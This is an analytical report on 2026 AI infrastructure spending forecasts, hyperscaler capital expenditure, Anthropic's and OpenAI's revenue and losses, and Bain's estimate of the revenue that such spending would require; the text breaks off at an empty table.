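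Capital expenditure, which Bain and Citi forecast, is the right measure of what it costs to build and equip data centers. Collins's running total shows how much money is already at stake. Gartner's total suits a company that sells technology and wants to know the size of its market. Double counting does little harm there, because a chipmaker and a server maker both have real sales. Oxford Economics's estimate comes closest to what businesses are willing to pay for AI, though part of that money goes to consultants and hardware makers rather than AI labs.

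Gartner's total is a poor guide to whether AI revenue can cover the cost of data centers, because it includes both spending on servers and the sales that are supposed to pay for them. A separate Gartner study estimates the revenue data centers need to break even. Hong (2026), in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*, reports the figure as a cumulative $8.5 trillion through 2030. It doesn't belong in a comparison of spending forecasts because it measures required revenue.

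## Check the figure against what companies spend now

Bain's figure of up to $780 billion for the hyperscalers' capital expenditure in 2026 looks slightly low compared with what the companies report each quarter. In their latest quarters, the five companies spent about $239 billion, nearly twice as much as a year earlier. At that pace they would spend $955 billion in a year.

| Company | Latest quarter | Capex in the quarter | Growth in a year | Plan for 2026 |
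|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | July to September | $78.7 billion | 118% | About $220 billion |
| Google | July to September | $51.4 billion | 114% | $195 billion to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | July to September | $45.2 billion | About 30% | About $170 billion |
| Meta | July to September | $34.9 billion | 80% | $135 billion to $145 billion |
| Oracle | June to August | $28.5 billion | 235% | $90 billion to $95 billion, for the year to May 2027 |
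| Total | | $238.7 billion | About 95% | $810 billion to $835 billion |

Most of these amounts come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly scoreboard on the blog Platformonomics. Microsoft's spending for the quarter comes from *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026). Its growth rate of about 30% is calculated from the 84% growth in the four largest companies' combined spending. Oracle's spending for the quarter comes from *甲骨文云收入大涨62%，资本开支激增至285亿美元* (凤凰网科技, 2026), and its plan comes from *Oracle Q1 Results* (Holloway, 2026).

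Oracle's plan doesn't match the calendar year because its financial year starts in June. It spent $28.5 billion from June to August, which leaves about $21 billion for each of the next three quarters under the plan, or roughly $50 billion for June to November. Oracle spent $8.5 billion from June to August 2025. If it spent at least that much in each of the two quarters before June 2026, its total for 2026 is $67 billion or more, and the five companies' total is at least $787 billion to $807 billion. Bain's figure is therefore between 1% and 7% too low, depending on how one counts Oracle's spending and where in their ranges the other companies finish.

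The $745 billion that Morales reported in July is the top of the range that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were then planning to spend, so it almost certainly leaves out Oracle. By the end of October, the top of that range had fallen to $740 billion after Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same total.

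The companies may not spend all this by December. Google needs to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the last quarter to meet its plan, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). Meta needs to spend $49 billion to $59 billion. Together, that is 30% to 53% more than the two companies spent in the third quarter. Microsoft had expected to spend more than $50 billion in the third quarter but fell short because other firms delivered some computing capacity late. Delays like this move spending into 2027 but don't cancel it.

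None of the four largest companies has given an amount for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion between them, about 37% more than in 2026.

### Adjust the total to Bain's definition

To compare the five companies' total with Bain's $1.5 trillion, one has to subtract what isn't AI infrastructure and add what everyone else builds.

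| Adjustment | Effect on the total | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's warehouses, robots and satellites | Down | $77 billion in 2026 |
| Data centers for ordinary cloud services | Down | Unknown |
| Sites that developers build and the five companies rent | Up | $33 billion over several years for two Meta projects |
| Chips that customers supply to Oracle | Up | Unknown |
| Smaller cloud firms, AI labs' own sites, China and governments | Up | $240 billion to $290 billion in 2026, together |

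Amazon is the main reason to adjust downward. D'Innocenzio (2026) points out in *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period* that Amazon's plan includes robots, semiconductors and satellites. Its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter. That is 65%, although Fitzgerald gives the share as 73%. If the share outside AWS is 35% for the whole year, about $77 billion of Amazon's $220 billion has little to do with data centers.

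Leases are harder to compare because each company counts them differently. Accountants treat some long leases, called finance leases, much like purchases on credit. Microsoft's $45.2 billion includes them. Its cash spending was $39.4 billion, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026). Amazon's plan for the year covers only cash spending, while Meta's includes its repayments on finance leases, as EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026) notes.

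Counting only cash spending at Amazon and Microsoft would lower the five companies' total of $239 billion for the quarter by less than 4%. But it can greatly change a single company's growth rate. Microsoft's capex grew by about 30% in a year with finance leases included, while its cash capex more than doubled.

Other leases count as rent, so the building never appears in the tenant's capex. Meta owns 20% of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that Fitzgerald expects to cost $41 billion, and will start renting them in 2028 and 2029. Its partners are paying the remaining $33 billion or so. A worldwide total should include what developers spend on such buildings, unless the tenant already counts the building in its own capex under a finance lease.

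Oracle gets some of its money and equipment from customers. On its September call with investors, Oracle put its quarterly capex at $18 billion after subtracting what customers had paid in advance, according to a Chinese transcript (龙玥, 2026, *甲骨文电话会*). The figure before that subtraction is the right one here, since the question is how much the world spends on data centers, regardless of whose money it is. Some of Oracle's customers also bring their own hardware, which is missing from Oracle's accounts and belongs in the total if none of the other four companies bought it.

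The last line of the table is Dell'Oro's worldwide total of nearly $1 trillion minus what the five hyperscalers spend. Excluding Amazon's other businesses, they spend roughly $710 billion to $760 billion, which leaves $240 billion to $290 billion for everyone else. Any error in Dell'Oro's total carries over to this remainder, which also includes spending on ordinary data centers.

These adjustments partly cancel out. A reasonable figure for worldwide spending on AI infrastructure in 2026 is between $770 billion (Gartner's forecast converted to Bain's definition) and $1 trillion (Citi's figure), so Bain's $780 billion is a usable starting point.

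### How fast spending would have to grow

Spending would have to grow 14% a year to get from Bain's figure for 2026 to its figure for 2031, or 8% a year if it started from Citi's $1 trillion. The table shows what the five companies would spend if they started at $780 billion and grew at a steady rate. The 70% rate is Bain's estimate of their growth over the three years to 2026.

| Growth per year | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2031 |
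|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | $0.89 trillion | $1.01 trillion | $1.16 trillion | $1.50 trillion |
| 25% | $0.98 trillion | $1.22 trillion | $1.52 trillion | $2.38 trillion |
| 40% | $1.09 trillion | $1.53 trillion | $2.14 trillion | $4.20 trillion |
| 70% | $1.33 trillion | $2.25 trillion | $3.83 trillion | $11.08 trillion |

Growth of 70% a year is unlikely to last, since the total in the bottom right corner is about a third of the yearly output of the United States. But at 40% a year, the five companies alone would pass $1.5 trillion in 2028, three years before Bain's date. Citi's forecast grows at about that rate until 2030. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍奕龙, 2026) reports that Amazon expects AWS's revenue to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would require many more data centers.

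The slowdown in Bain's projection would have to start soon. If spending rises by 40% in 2027, to about $1.1 trillion, it can then grow by only 8% a year without passing $1.5 trillion before 2031. The $1.5 trillion figure is surprisingly low, given that Bain presents it as an upper limit.

Bain has also estimated too low before. In 2025 it expected the world's data centers to require about $500 billion a year in 2030. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $515 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Some of that went to Amazon's warehouses, but the rest still came close to what Bain had expected the whole world to spend in 2030.

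### What could slow the growth

Money is the most likely limit. Free cash flow is the cash a company's business brings in minus its capital expenditure (capex), so it is what the company has left to pay for more building. The four largest companies had a combined free cash flow of $62 billion over the past twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Raising their capex from about $730 billion to $1 trillion would take about $270 billion more, which is over four times their free cash flow. The rest would have to come from higher earnings or from lenders and shareholders.

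Amazon's capital spending is growing faster than the cash from its operations. In the twelve months to September its operations brought in $168.3 billion in cash, 29% more than a year earlier, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). That cash rose by about $38 billion, while purchases of property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion. Google's capex in the third quarter was 121% of the cash from its operations, by Rijo's figures.

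A company that runs out of free cash flow can still raise its capex as fast as its cash from operations grows. If all five companies did that, and their cash from operations grew at Amazon's 29% a year, their combined capex would pass $1.5 trillion in 2029. That is fast growth for companies this large, and an economic downturn or disappointing AI sales would slow it. Even so, a shortage of cash alone wouldn't bring capex growth down to 14%. Something else would have to go wrong, such as lenders and shareholders losing patience.

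Electrical power could also be a limit. Bain's model requires an average of 30 GW of new data center capacity a year. Oracle delivered 0.85 GW to its customers in its latest quarter, nearly three times as much as in the quarter before. At that pace, it would add 3.4 GW a year, so reaching Bain's average would take about nine companies building at that rate.

Problems with gas supply and permits can delay such projects. A pipeline that will supply Oracle's site in New Mexico is behind schedule, according to a Bloomberg story cited by 凤凰网科技, and Oracle is still applying for an air permit. The company says the project is on time. Amazon has had less trouble so far. It told investors in July that it was on track to double its 2025 power capacity by the end of 2027, or about 41% growth a year.

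Little evidence so far suggests that weak demand is limiting spending. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said even $220 billion wouldn't buy enough capacity to meet demand in 2026, and that he expected another shortfall in 2027. Jassy has an interest in saying so, but Microsoft also reports more demand than it can supply.

Bain's path therefore looks too low for 2027 and 2028. Its figure for 2031 could still be right if spending overshoots and then falls back, but steady growth of 14% a year is the least likely way to reach it.

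### Separate price from quantity

Chip shortages can slow construction, but they also raise spending because buyers pay more for each chip. Spending is the price of equipment times the amount companies buy, so if the price rises by 10% and the amount by 50%, spending rises by 65% (1.10 × 1.50 = 1.65).

Amazon has come close to publishing that calculation. In February it planned to spend $200 billion in 2026, and in July it raised that to $220 billion. Fierce Network's *Amazon's AI infrastructure bill just got $20B bigger* attributes the increase to rising memory prices. Jassy said in July that the company was still on pace with its planned capacity, so Amazon expected to pay 10% more for roughly the same data centers.

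Amazon spent $128 billion in 2025, and its plan for 2026 is 72% higher. The extra $20 billion for memory explains part of that rise, but without it spending would still grow by 56%. The 56% may still include some price increases, because memory and other parts could have become more expensive between 2025 and February 2026.

The other companies haven't said how much memory prices have added to their spending, so any total is a guess. If memory also added 10% to their plans, it accounts for about $65 billion of the $720 billion to $740 billion the four largest companies plan to spend. The share is probably higher, because Amazon's plan includes warehouses, which need little memory. If the whole $20 billion fell on AWS, the cost of its data centers rose by about 16%, and the same increase at Google, Meta and Microsoft would bring the total to about $90 billion.

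In January the four companies' spending plans totaled about $640 billion, including Fitzgerald's estimate for Microsoft. By October the total had risen by between $80 billion and $100 billion. On these assumptions, higher memory prices could explain most of that increase, so the higher plans may not mean that the companies had decided to build much more.

Reports of company spending are easily garbled, as Microsoft's case shows. About three-quarters of its capex in the third quarter went to short-lived assets. 格隆汇 describes these as memory chips and similar items, which suggests that Microsoft spent some $34 billion mostly on memory. *微软最新财报出炉* (陆涵之, 2026) gives a fuller version of the same remark, saying that the money went mainly to processors and that the amount includes higher memory and storage costs. Microsoft didn't say how much those costs had risen.

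Morgan Stanley may put memory's share of spending much higher. According to a September headline in the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经, the bank forecasts $1.2 trillion of cloud capex worldwide in 2027, more than half of it for memory. By Epoch AI's figures, computing hardware makes up 68% of the cost of a data center, so memory would have to account for most of the hardware cost. That is hard to believe unless the bank includes the memory built into GPUs and expects memory prices to keep rising. If the forecast is right, a 20% fall in memory prices would cut total spending by at least 10%, even if companies bought the same number of servers.

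Renting GPUs has become more expensive too, not just buying memory. Oracle told investors that it rented out again all the GPUs whose contracts ended in its latest quarter, at prices 20% above the old contracts, though most of the chips were at least four years old. Old chips normally rent for less each year, so computing capacity itself must be scarce.

Bain's $1.5 trillion could therefore buy quite different amounts of computing, depending on memory prices in 2031, and it isn't clear what prices Bain assumed. If equipment stays 10% more expensive than it was at the start of 2026, $1.5 trillion will buy what about $1.36 trillion would have bought then. If memory makers build enough factories to end the shortage, as they have after earlier shortages, the world could build everything in Bain's model for noticeably less.

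## Measure what AI earns now

AI revenue differs at each link in the chain from chipmaker to chatbot user, so comparing it with spending requires choosing a link. Chipmakers' sales are the worst choice. When Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, sells to a hyperscaler, the sale is part of the hyperscaler's capital expenditure, so comparing chip sales with data center spending mostly counts the same money on both sides.

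Cloud providers' sales are a better measure, but they include sales to AI labs, which pay part of their bills with investors' money. A cloud provider records the same sale whether the lab got the money from subscribers or from selling shares. Investors will eventually stop funding the labs if revenue from subscribers doesn't replace their money.

The labs' sales are closer to what users pay, but they exclude what software companies charge for products built on a lab's model. If a software firm pays a lab $2 to use its model and sells the finished program for $10, the lab's revenue is $2. People could disagree about how much of the other $8 is AI revenue, since the customer might have paid $7 for the same program without AI.

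Final customers are the people and businesses that use AI themselves instead of selling it on. Their payments are the right figure to compare with required revenue, the sales that would justify a given level of spending, because in the long run those payments have to cover every cost of supplying AI, from the labs' salaries to the chips. A full count would have to include thousands of software firms, so the two largest independent labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, are a practical place to start.

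### What the two labs earn

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion from July to September 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The figure comes from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, so the company is legally responsible for it. OpenAI is still private, and the press gets its figures from investors and leaked documents. Its revenue was about $10 billion in the same quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026).

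| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Together | Growth on the quarter before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.4 billion | – |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion | $18.3 billion | 76% |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion | $27.0 billion | 47% |

The first-quarter amounts are calculated from each lab's second-quarter growth rate. Anthropic's first-quarter amount is consistent with the $33.2 billion that AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) gives for the first nine months.

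Multiplying the two labs' combined third-quarter revenue by four gives about $108 billion a year. Their revenue for 2026 will be less than that because their sales were much lower at the start of the year.

OpenAI prefers to quote annualized revenue, which was about $50 billion at the end of both September and November, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. The September figure is more than four times OpenAI's third-quarter revenue because sales rose during the quarter. If OpenAI took in a twelfth of $50 billion in September, or about $4.2 billion, then its revenue in July and August averaged $2.9 billion a month.

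If OpenAI's monthly sales stay at September's level, it will take in $12.5 billion in the last quarter of 2026, 25% more than in the third. Its next quarterly result could therefore show healthy growth even if monthly sales have not grown since September. If Anthropic also repeats its third-quarter sales, the two labs will together take in about $85 billion in 2026.

This arithmetic assumes that OpenAI uses the usual method of multiplying one month's revenue by 12. The company declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the figure. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) describes the figure as a mixture of income from active subscriptions and a year's usage projected from recent data. A few busy weeks could change such a projection.

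### How partner sales changed OpenAI's figure

*Scoop* (Mills, 2026) put OpenAI's annualized revenue at nearly $70 billion on September 29, the day Bain published its report. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put it at $50 billion. The difference came from accounting. OpenAI had given investors the higher number so they could compare it with Anthropic's.

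Anthropic and OpenAI both sell some of their AI through cloud providers. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for Anthropic's AI, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense, which is called gross reporting. OpenAI uses net reporting for certain partner sales and records only its own share. US accounting rules allow either method, depending on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the service.

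The choice makes fairly little difference for Anthropic. It pays cloud partners about 16% of its sales through them, and those sales made up half of its revenue in 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion*. If the proportions are the same in 2026, net reporting would lower Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by 8%, to about $15.6 billion.

Switching to gross reporting added 40% to OpenAI's revenue, which a 16% cut for partners can't explain. For their 16% to equal the added $20 billion, partners would have to sell $125 billion of OpenAI's products a year, far more than OpenAI's total revenue by either method. OpenAI's partners must keep a much larger share than Anthropic's do, or OpenAI must leave some of their sales out of its revenue. Reuters reports that OpenAI doesn't include sales through partners such as Amazon's and Google's clouds, which supports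 the second explanation.

News reports treated the $50 billion as a correction, and it is the right figure for judging OpenAI as a business. But gross reporting is better for measuring what final customers pay, because it counts the full $100 a customer spends on AI, however the seller and the lab divide it. If the ratio of 70 to 50 also held for the whole third quarter, customers paid about $14 billion for OpenAI's products. The two labs' total would then be $31 billion for the quarter, or $124 billion a year.

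### What the cloud providers earn

Adding up different companies' AI revenue can count the same money twice. Microsoft recorded $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the third quarter, as Bishop (2026) reports in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*. OpenAI's own revenue for the quarter was also about $10 billion. Adding the two figures would give about $20 billion of "AI revenue", although OpenAI's customers paid only half of that. The amounts match by coincidence, but there would be overlap even if they differed, because computing is one of the labs' largest costs.

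Microsoft's $10 billion includes its share of OpenAI's revenue as well as computing bills, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026). Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, an average of $6 billion a quarter. OpenAI has not yet paid all of this money, and owed Microsoft $7.2 billion at the end of September, up from $6 billion in June.

OpenAI also accounts for much of the growth of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Azure's revenue was $33.2 billion in the quarter, up 48%, or almost $11 billion, from a year earlier. If OpenAI's quarterly payments rose steadily during the year to June, they began below that year's $6 billion average and have since grown by more than $4 billion. If most of that increase went to Azure, OpenAI supplied over a third of Azure's growth.

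Microsoft's other AI customers bring in far less than OpenAI. In August, *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) reported an analysis of Microsoft's filings. If the 70% share still applied in the third quarter, Microsoft's AI revenue was about $14.3 billion, including $4.3 billion from customers other than OpenAI.

Adding that $4.3 billion to the labs' reported revenue gives about $31 billion for the quarter, the same total as counting OpenAI's partner sales in full. Doing both would risk another double count, because Microsoft is one of the partners that sell OpenAI's models.

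Amazon's published figures are less useful because AWS revenue covers ordinary storage, databases and web hosting as well as AI. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that AWS had revenue of $46 billion in the quarter, up 39%, its fastest growth in nearly five years.

The closest thing to an AI figure is Amazon's description of Bedrock, which gives businesses access to AI models from several companies, including Anthropic. Amazon calls it a multibillion-dollar service, the fastest-growing of that size in AWS's history. 鲍奕龙 reports from Amazon's call with investors that Fortune 500 companies spent nearly seven times as much on Bedrock as a year earlier. But Anthropic's revenue already includes what customers pay for its models on Bedrock, because it counts partner sales in full.

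Adding all AWS and Azure revenue to that of the two labs would give $106 billion for the quarter, or about $425 billion a year. That is four times the labs' revenue, and most of the difference is either ordinary cloud business or what the labs themselves pay for cloud services.

Order backlogs are an even less suitable measure of what AI earns now, because they are promises to pay in later years, some of them by labs that don't yet have the money. AWS has $578 billion of unfilled orders, and Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026) gives $677 billion for Microsoft's commercial contracts. In October 2025, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, which could make up around a third of Microsoft's backlog.

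Google and Meta earn much of their AI income indirectly. Both use AI to choose which advertisements people see, and Google also uses it to answer searches. If better targeting makes an advertisement worth 5% more, the extra money is a return on AI, but it appears in the accounts as advertising revenue. Measuring it requires knowing what the companies would have earned without AI. AI can also reduce advertising revenue, since someone who gets an answer from a chatbot may never see the advertisements beside search results.

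### Compare revenue with spending

At their third-quarter pace, the two labs earn $108 billion a year, about one-seventh of the $780 billion that Bain expects the hyperscalers to spend in 2026. That fraction depends on which periods one compares.

| Comparison | Labs' revenue | Capital expenditure | Spending per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter pace against spending in 2026 | $108 billion | $780 billion | $7 |
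| Estimated revenue for 2026 against spending in 2026 | $85 billion | $780 billion | $9 |
| Latest quarter of 2026 for both | $27 billion | $239 billion | $9 |
| Same quarter of 2025 for both | $4.8 billion | $122 billion | $25 |
| Third-quarter pace against Bain's figure for 2031 | $108 billion | $1,500 billion | $14 |

One-seventh slightly overstates the labs' revenue relative to spending, because it compares their recent pace of revenue with a full year of spending. Matching the periods gives about one-ninth. In a year, the labs' revenue grew more than fivefold while the hyperscalers' spending roughly doubled, so spending per dollar of revenue fell by almost two-thirds. The amounts for 2025 are calculated from growth rates and are less exact than the others, but the fall is too large to be a rounding error.

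The last row divides spending in 2031 by revenue in 2026, which is a mistake because it allows for five years of growth in spending but none in revenue. Bain's $1.5 trillion should be compared with an estimate of revenue in 2031. The same mistake a year ago would have been much worse. In the third quarter of 2025 the two labs were earning about $19 billion a year, so dividing the $780 billion planned for 2026 by that figure would have given a ratio of about 40 to 1. The actual ratio for 2026 turned out to be between 7 and 9 to 1.

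Even with matching years, the comparison leaves out a lot of revenue. It omits AI sold by Google, Microsoft, Chinese labs and smaller firms, whatever AI adds to the price of other software, and the effect on advertising and search, which could be large. Together, these sources would have to bring in another $87 billion a year for the ratio to fall from 7 to 4. The $780 billion is also only a rough match for worldwide spending on AI infrastructure.

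Estimates for the whole industry don't establish how much AI earns. Gartner's November forecast for 2026 is $58 billion for generative AI models and AI assistants combined. Anthropic and OpenAI alone had earned about $56 billion by the end of September, so either Gartner counts some of their sales in other categories, such as software, or its forecast is too low. Oxford Economics's figure of $340 billion for 2025 is much higher, but it includes consulting and hardware.

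AI spending buys assets that will bring in revenue for years, so a 7-to-1 ratio of spending to revenue doesn't mean the industry loses $6 for every $1 it earns.

### Growth since the summer

Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third. Percentage growth normally slows as a company gets bigger, but Anthropic's growth in dollars also fell, from about $6.9 billion to $5.4 billion. One reason was price cuts and discounts, which Nolan reports reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. If customers had used just as much AI at the old prices, third-quarter revenue would have grown about 51%.

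By contrast, OpenAI's revenue growth rose from 18% in the second quarter to almost 50% in the third. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the increase to new models, large price cuts and more work on AI agents, which carry out tasks for customers. Price cuts can increase revenue if they attract enough extra use, but they also put pressure on competitors to charge less.

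OpenAI's annualized revenue has hardly moved since September. It ended November about 20% below the company's target, which must have been around $62 billion. According to Forlini, the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2, was at least partly responsible. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly and points to its business sales, whose annualized revenue doubled in the third quarter. Advertising revenue is still small. In August it was on course to reach $1 billion a year, based on figures in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026), or about 2% of annualized revenue.

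Two flat months at one lab are weak evidence about demand for AI in general, because customers can move to a competitor. Forlini reports that Google's newest model is gaining market share. In October, Reuters cited sources who expected Anthropic's annualized revenue to reach $100 billion by the end of the year. That would require 47% growth from its third-quarter pace, the same as its growth last quarter.

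The two labs' combined revenue grew 47% in a single quarter, which is still more than the 37% Fitzgerald expects the four largest companies' spending to grow in all of 2027. Revenue growth could slow a good deal further before spending began to grow faster than revenue again.

### Profits and losses

OpenAI's loss exceeded its revenue in the third quarter, with an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion. The adjusted loss was $10.1 billion in the second quarter. The third-quarter figure leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including that pay, the loss was $13.5 billion.

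OpenAI's loss is growing more slowly than its revenue. Its adjusted loss per dollar of revenue fell from about $1.50 in the second quarter to $1.09 in the third. The company expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, more than it had planned, and a source told Forlini that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet. At $45 billion a year, that money would last almost three years.

Anthropic is close to breaking even. It had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. The loss includes $2 billion in non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The company mainly blames the loss on computing it rented at short notice, which costs much more than computing under its long-term contracts.

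Anthropic's net loss is much larger, but it is a poor guide to the business. It was $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, three times the company's revenue. AP attributes $94 billion of that to an accounting adjustment for financing agreements. In the third quarter, most of the net loss came from notes that investors can exchange for shares. The notes rose in value as Anthropic did, and accountants record that increase as a loss even though Anthropic paid nothing out.

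The cloud providers, by contrast, make large profits. AWS's operating profit rose to $17.8 billion from $11.4 billion a year earlier, on revenue of $46 billion, according to Newsroom America. Some of that profit depends on investors continuing to fund the labs. Microsoft's $10 billion from OpenAI was equal to more than 40% of OpenAI's third-quarter costs, which were about $23.5 billion.

The hyperscalers' net profits are less reliable because several of them own shares in the labs, and their profits include gains and losses on those investments, which don't measure what customers paid for AI. Amazon's profit for the third quarter of 2025 included $9.5 billion in pre-tax gains on its investment in Anthropic. Microsoft's accounts for the same quarter included a $3.1 billion loss on its investment in OpenAI.

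Anthropic has committed to spend $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, and $70 billion of that is due within 12 months. At its third-quarter pace, it earns $68 billion a year.

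## Calculate the revenue that the spending requires

Bain expects up to $1.5 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure in 2031, and assumes that capital expenditure will be about 25% of the AI industry's revenue. Dividing $1.5 trillion by 0.25 gives a required revenue of $6 trillion a year.

Because the $1.5 trillion is an upper projection, so is the $6 trillion of revenue it requires. The required revenue is four times the spending, so spending of $1 trillion would require $4 trillion.

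Talking Points Memo compares the $6 trillion with Gartner's forecast of just under $6.4 trillion for all the world's IT spending in 2026. According to Dina, Bain's David Crawford told reporters that funding the infrastructure would require world output to grow about one percentage point faster each year. World output is roughly $120 trillion, so five years of that extra growth would add about $6 trillion. Crawford seems to treat all the required revenue as new economic activity rather than money diverted from other spending.

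Bain calls its 25% assumption "ambitious but reasonable", and 金融界 reports that it follows existing trends at cloud providers. Bain probably calls it "ambitious" because a quarter of sales is a lot for most businesses to invest. A lower, more typical ratio would put the required revenue above $6 trillion.

### What the ratio leaves out

A capex-to-revenue ratio is easy to calculate from a company's accounts, but it doesn't show whether the spending pays off. LPL Financial's *Beyond the Numbers* (2026) argues that investors should ask what the assets earn over their lives rather than how much or how quickly companies spend.

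The ratio of capex to revenue leaves out running costs, so it doesn't show whether a company makes a profit. At 25%, a company has $75 of every $100 in sales left after capex. If it spends $40 on electricity, staff and developing models, it keeps $35 before interest and tax. If it spends $90, it is $15 short. Real companies differ at least as much. AWS's operating profit was 39% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's costs were more than twice its revenue.

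The ratio also depends on how long equipment lasts. Suppose a company owns $100 million of servers that last five years and bring in $80 million a year. To stay the same size, it replaces a fifth of them each year for $20 million, which is 25% of its revenue. It would spend $33 million a year, or 42% of revenue, if the servers lasted three years, and $14 million, or 18%, if they lasted seven.

Longer-lasting servers are good for their owner, but they lower the ratio, and dividing by a lower ratio raises the required revenue. At 18%, Bain's method would require more than $8 trillion. The method goes wrong here because a past ratio shows how much cloud providers earned for each dollar of capex, not the minimum they needed to earn to make the spending worthwhile.

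Growth raises the ratio. If the same company grows its capacity by half, it buys $50 million of servers on top of the $20 million of replacements. Its ratio rises to 88% until the new servers bring in money, even though its prices and customers haven't changed.

On Bain's figures, the industry would still be growing in 2031. If spending rises by 14% a year from $780 billion and each dollar of equipment earns as much as in the example, the equipment bought from 2027 to 2031 would bring in about $4.7 trillion in 2031. Spending that year would be 32% of revenue. A growing industry could therefore earn $1.3 trillion less than Bain requires and still earn as much per dollar of equipment as a settled industry that spends 25% of its revenue. The $1.3 trillion is a rough figure because the example treats buildings as if they wore out as fast as servers.

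It is also unclear whose revenue the 25% refers to. Cooter describes it as the hyperscalers' capex divided by revenue, while Dina refers to the revenue of the whole industry. The difference matters because cloud providers receive only part of what final customers pay for AI, which was 60 cents of each dollar in the invented example of the chatbot subscription. At that rate, $6 trillion from final customers would give cloud providers $3.6 trillion, and capex would be 42% of their revenue. Final customers would have to pay $10 trillion to bring that down to 25%. The real effect is smaller, since companies such as Google run their own models and sell them directly.

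### Compare 25% with actual ratios

For more than a decade after the 2008 financial crisis, the hyperscalers kept their capital spending low relative to their sales (Cingari, *AI Overdrive*, 2026). The table's 2023 ratios come from the companies' annual reports, and its 2026 ratios come from CreditSights' *Hyperscaler Capex 2026*.

| Company | Capex-to-revenue ratio, 2023 | Expected ratio, 2026 |
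|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 9% | 25% |
| Google | 10% | 46% |
| Microsoft | 13% | 47% |
| Oracle | 17% | 86% |
| Meta | 20% | 54% |

CreditSights calculated its ratios of spending to sales before several of the companies raised their plans. Amazon has since raised its plan from $200 billion to $220 billion, which would be about 28% of the sales figure CreditSights used. Amazon, Google and Meta together were on course to spend about 35% of their sales.

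Such ratios are unusual even for a technology boom. In February 2026, Morgan Stanley expected the five companies' ratio to pass the peak of the dot-com bubble, according to Longport's *More intense than the Internet bubble!* (2026). Poleg's *Hyperscaler capex vs. revenue* finds that the companies' capital spending has grown more than twice as fast as their revenue since 2021.

Bain's 25% is about double the five companies' combined ratio in 2023 (roughly 12%) and well below most of their ratios in 2026. But whole-company ratios are a poor guide to AI, because the revenue includes Amazon's shops, Google's advertising and Microsoft's office software.

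AWS is a better match for Bain's "cloud providers", since Amazon reports AWS's capital spending and revenue separately. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* shows AWS's ratio of capital spending to revenue falling gradually from 2015 to 2023 and then rising steeply. The ratio was about 27% in 2023, according to Amazon's annual report, and 111% in the third quarter of 2026, when AWS had capital spending of $51.1 billion and revenue of $46 billion.

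So Bain's 25% is close to AWS's lowest ratio, from 2023, when AWS cut its capital spending. S&P Global (2026) divides investment cycles into four phases: build, stretch, overshoot and digest. Companies invest less in the digest phase, after returns on new projects have fallen below the cost of financing them. AWS seemed to be briefly in that phase in 2023, which makes that year a strange model for 2031, when Bain expects spending to reach a new high.

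The 2026 ratios can't last either without outside money. Epoch AI points out that the five companies' free cash flow will fall to zero or below if spending keeps growing on trend. A sustainable ratio for a growing cloud business is therefore probably far below 111%, but above 27%, since AWS made profits for years at higher ratios.

### How the answer changes with the ratio

The table applies other ratios to the same $1.5 trillion of spending.

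| Ratio | Required revenue | What would have to be true of the AI industry |
|---|---|---|
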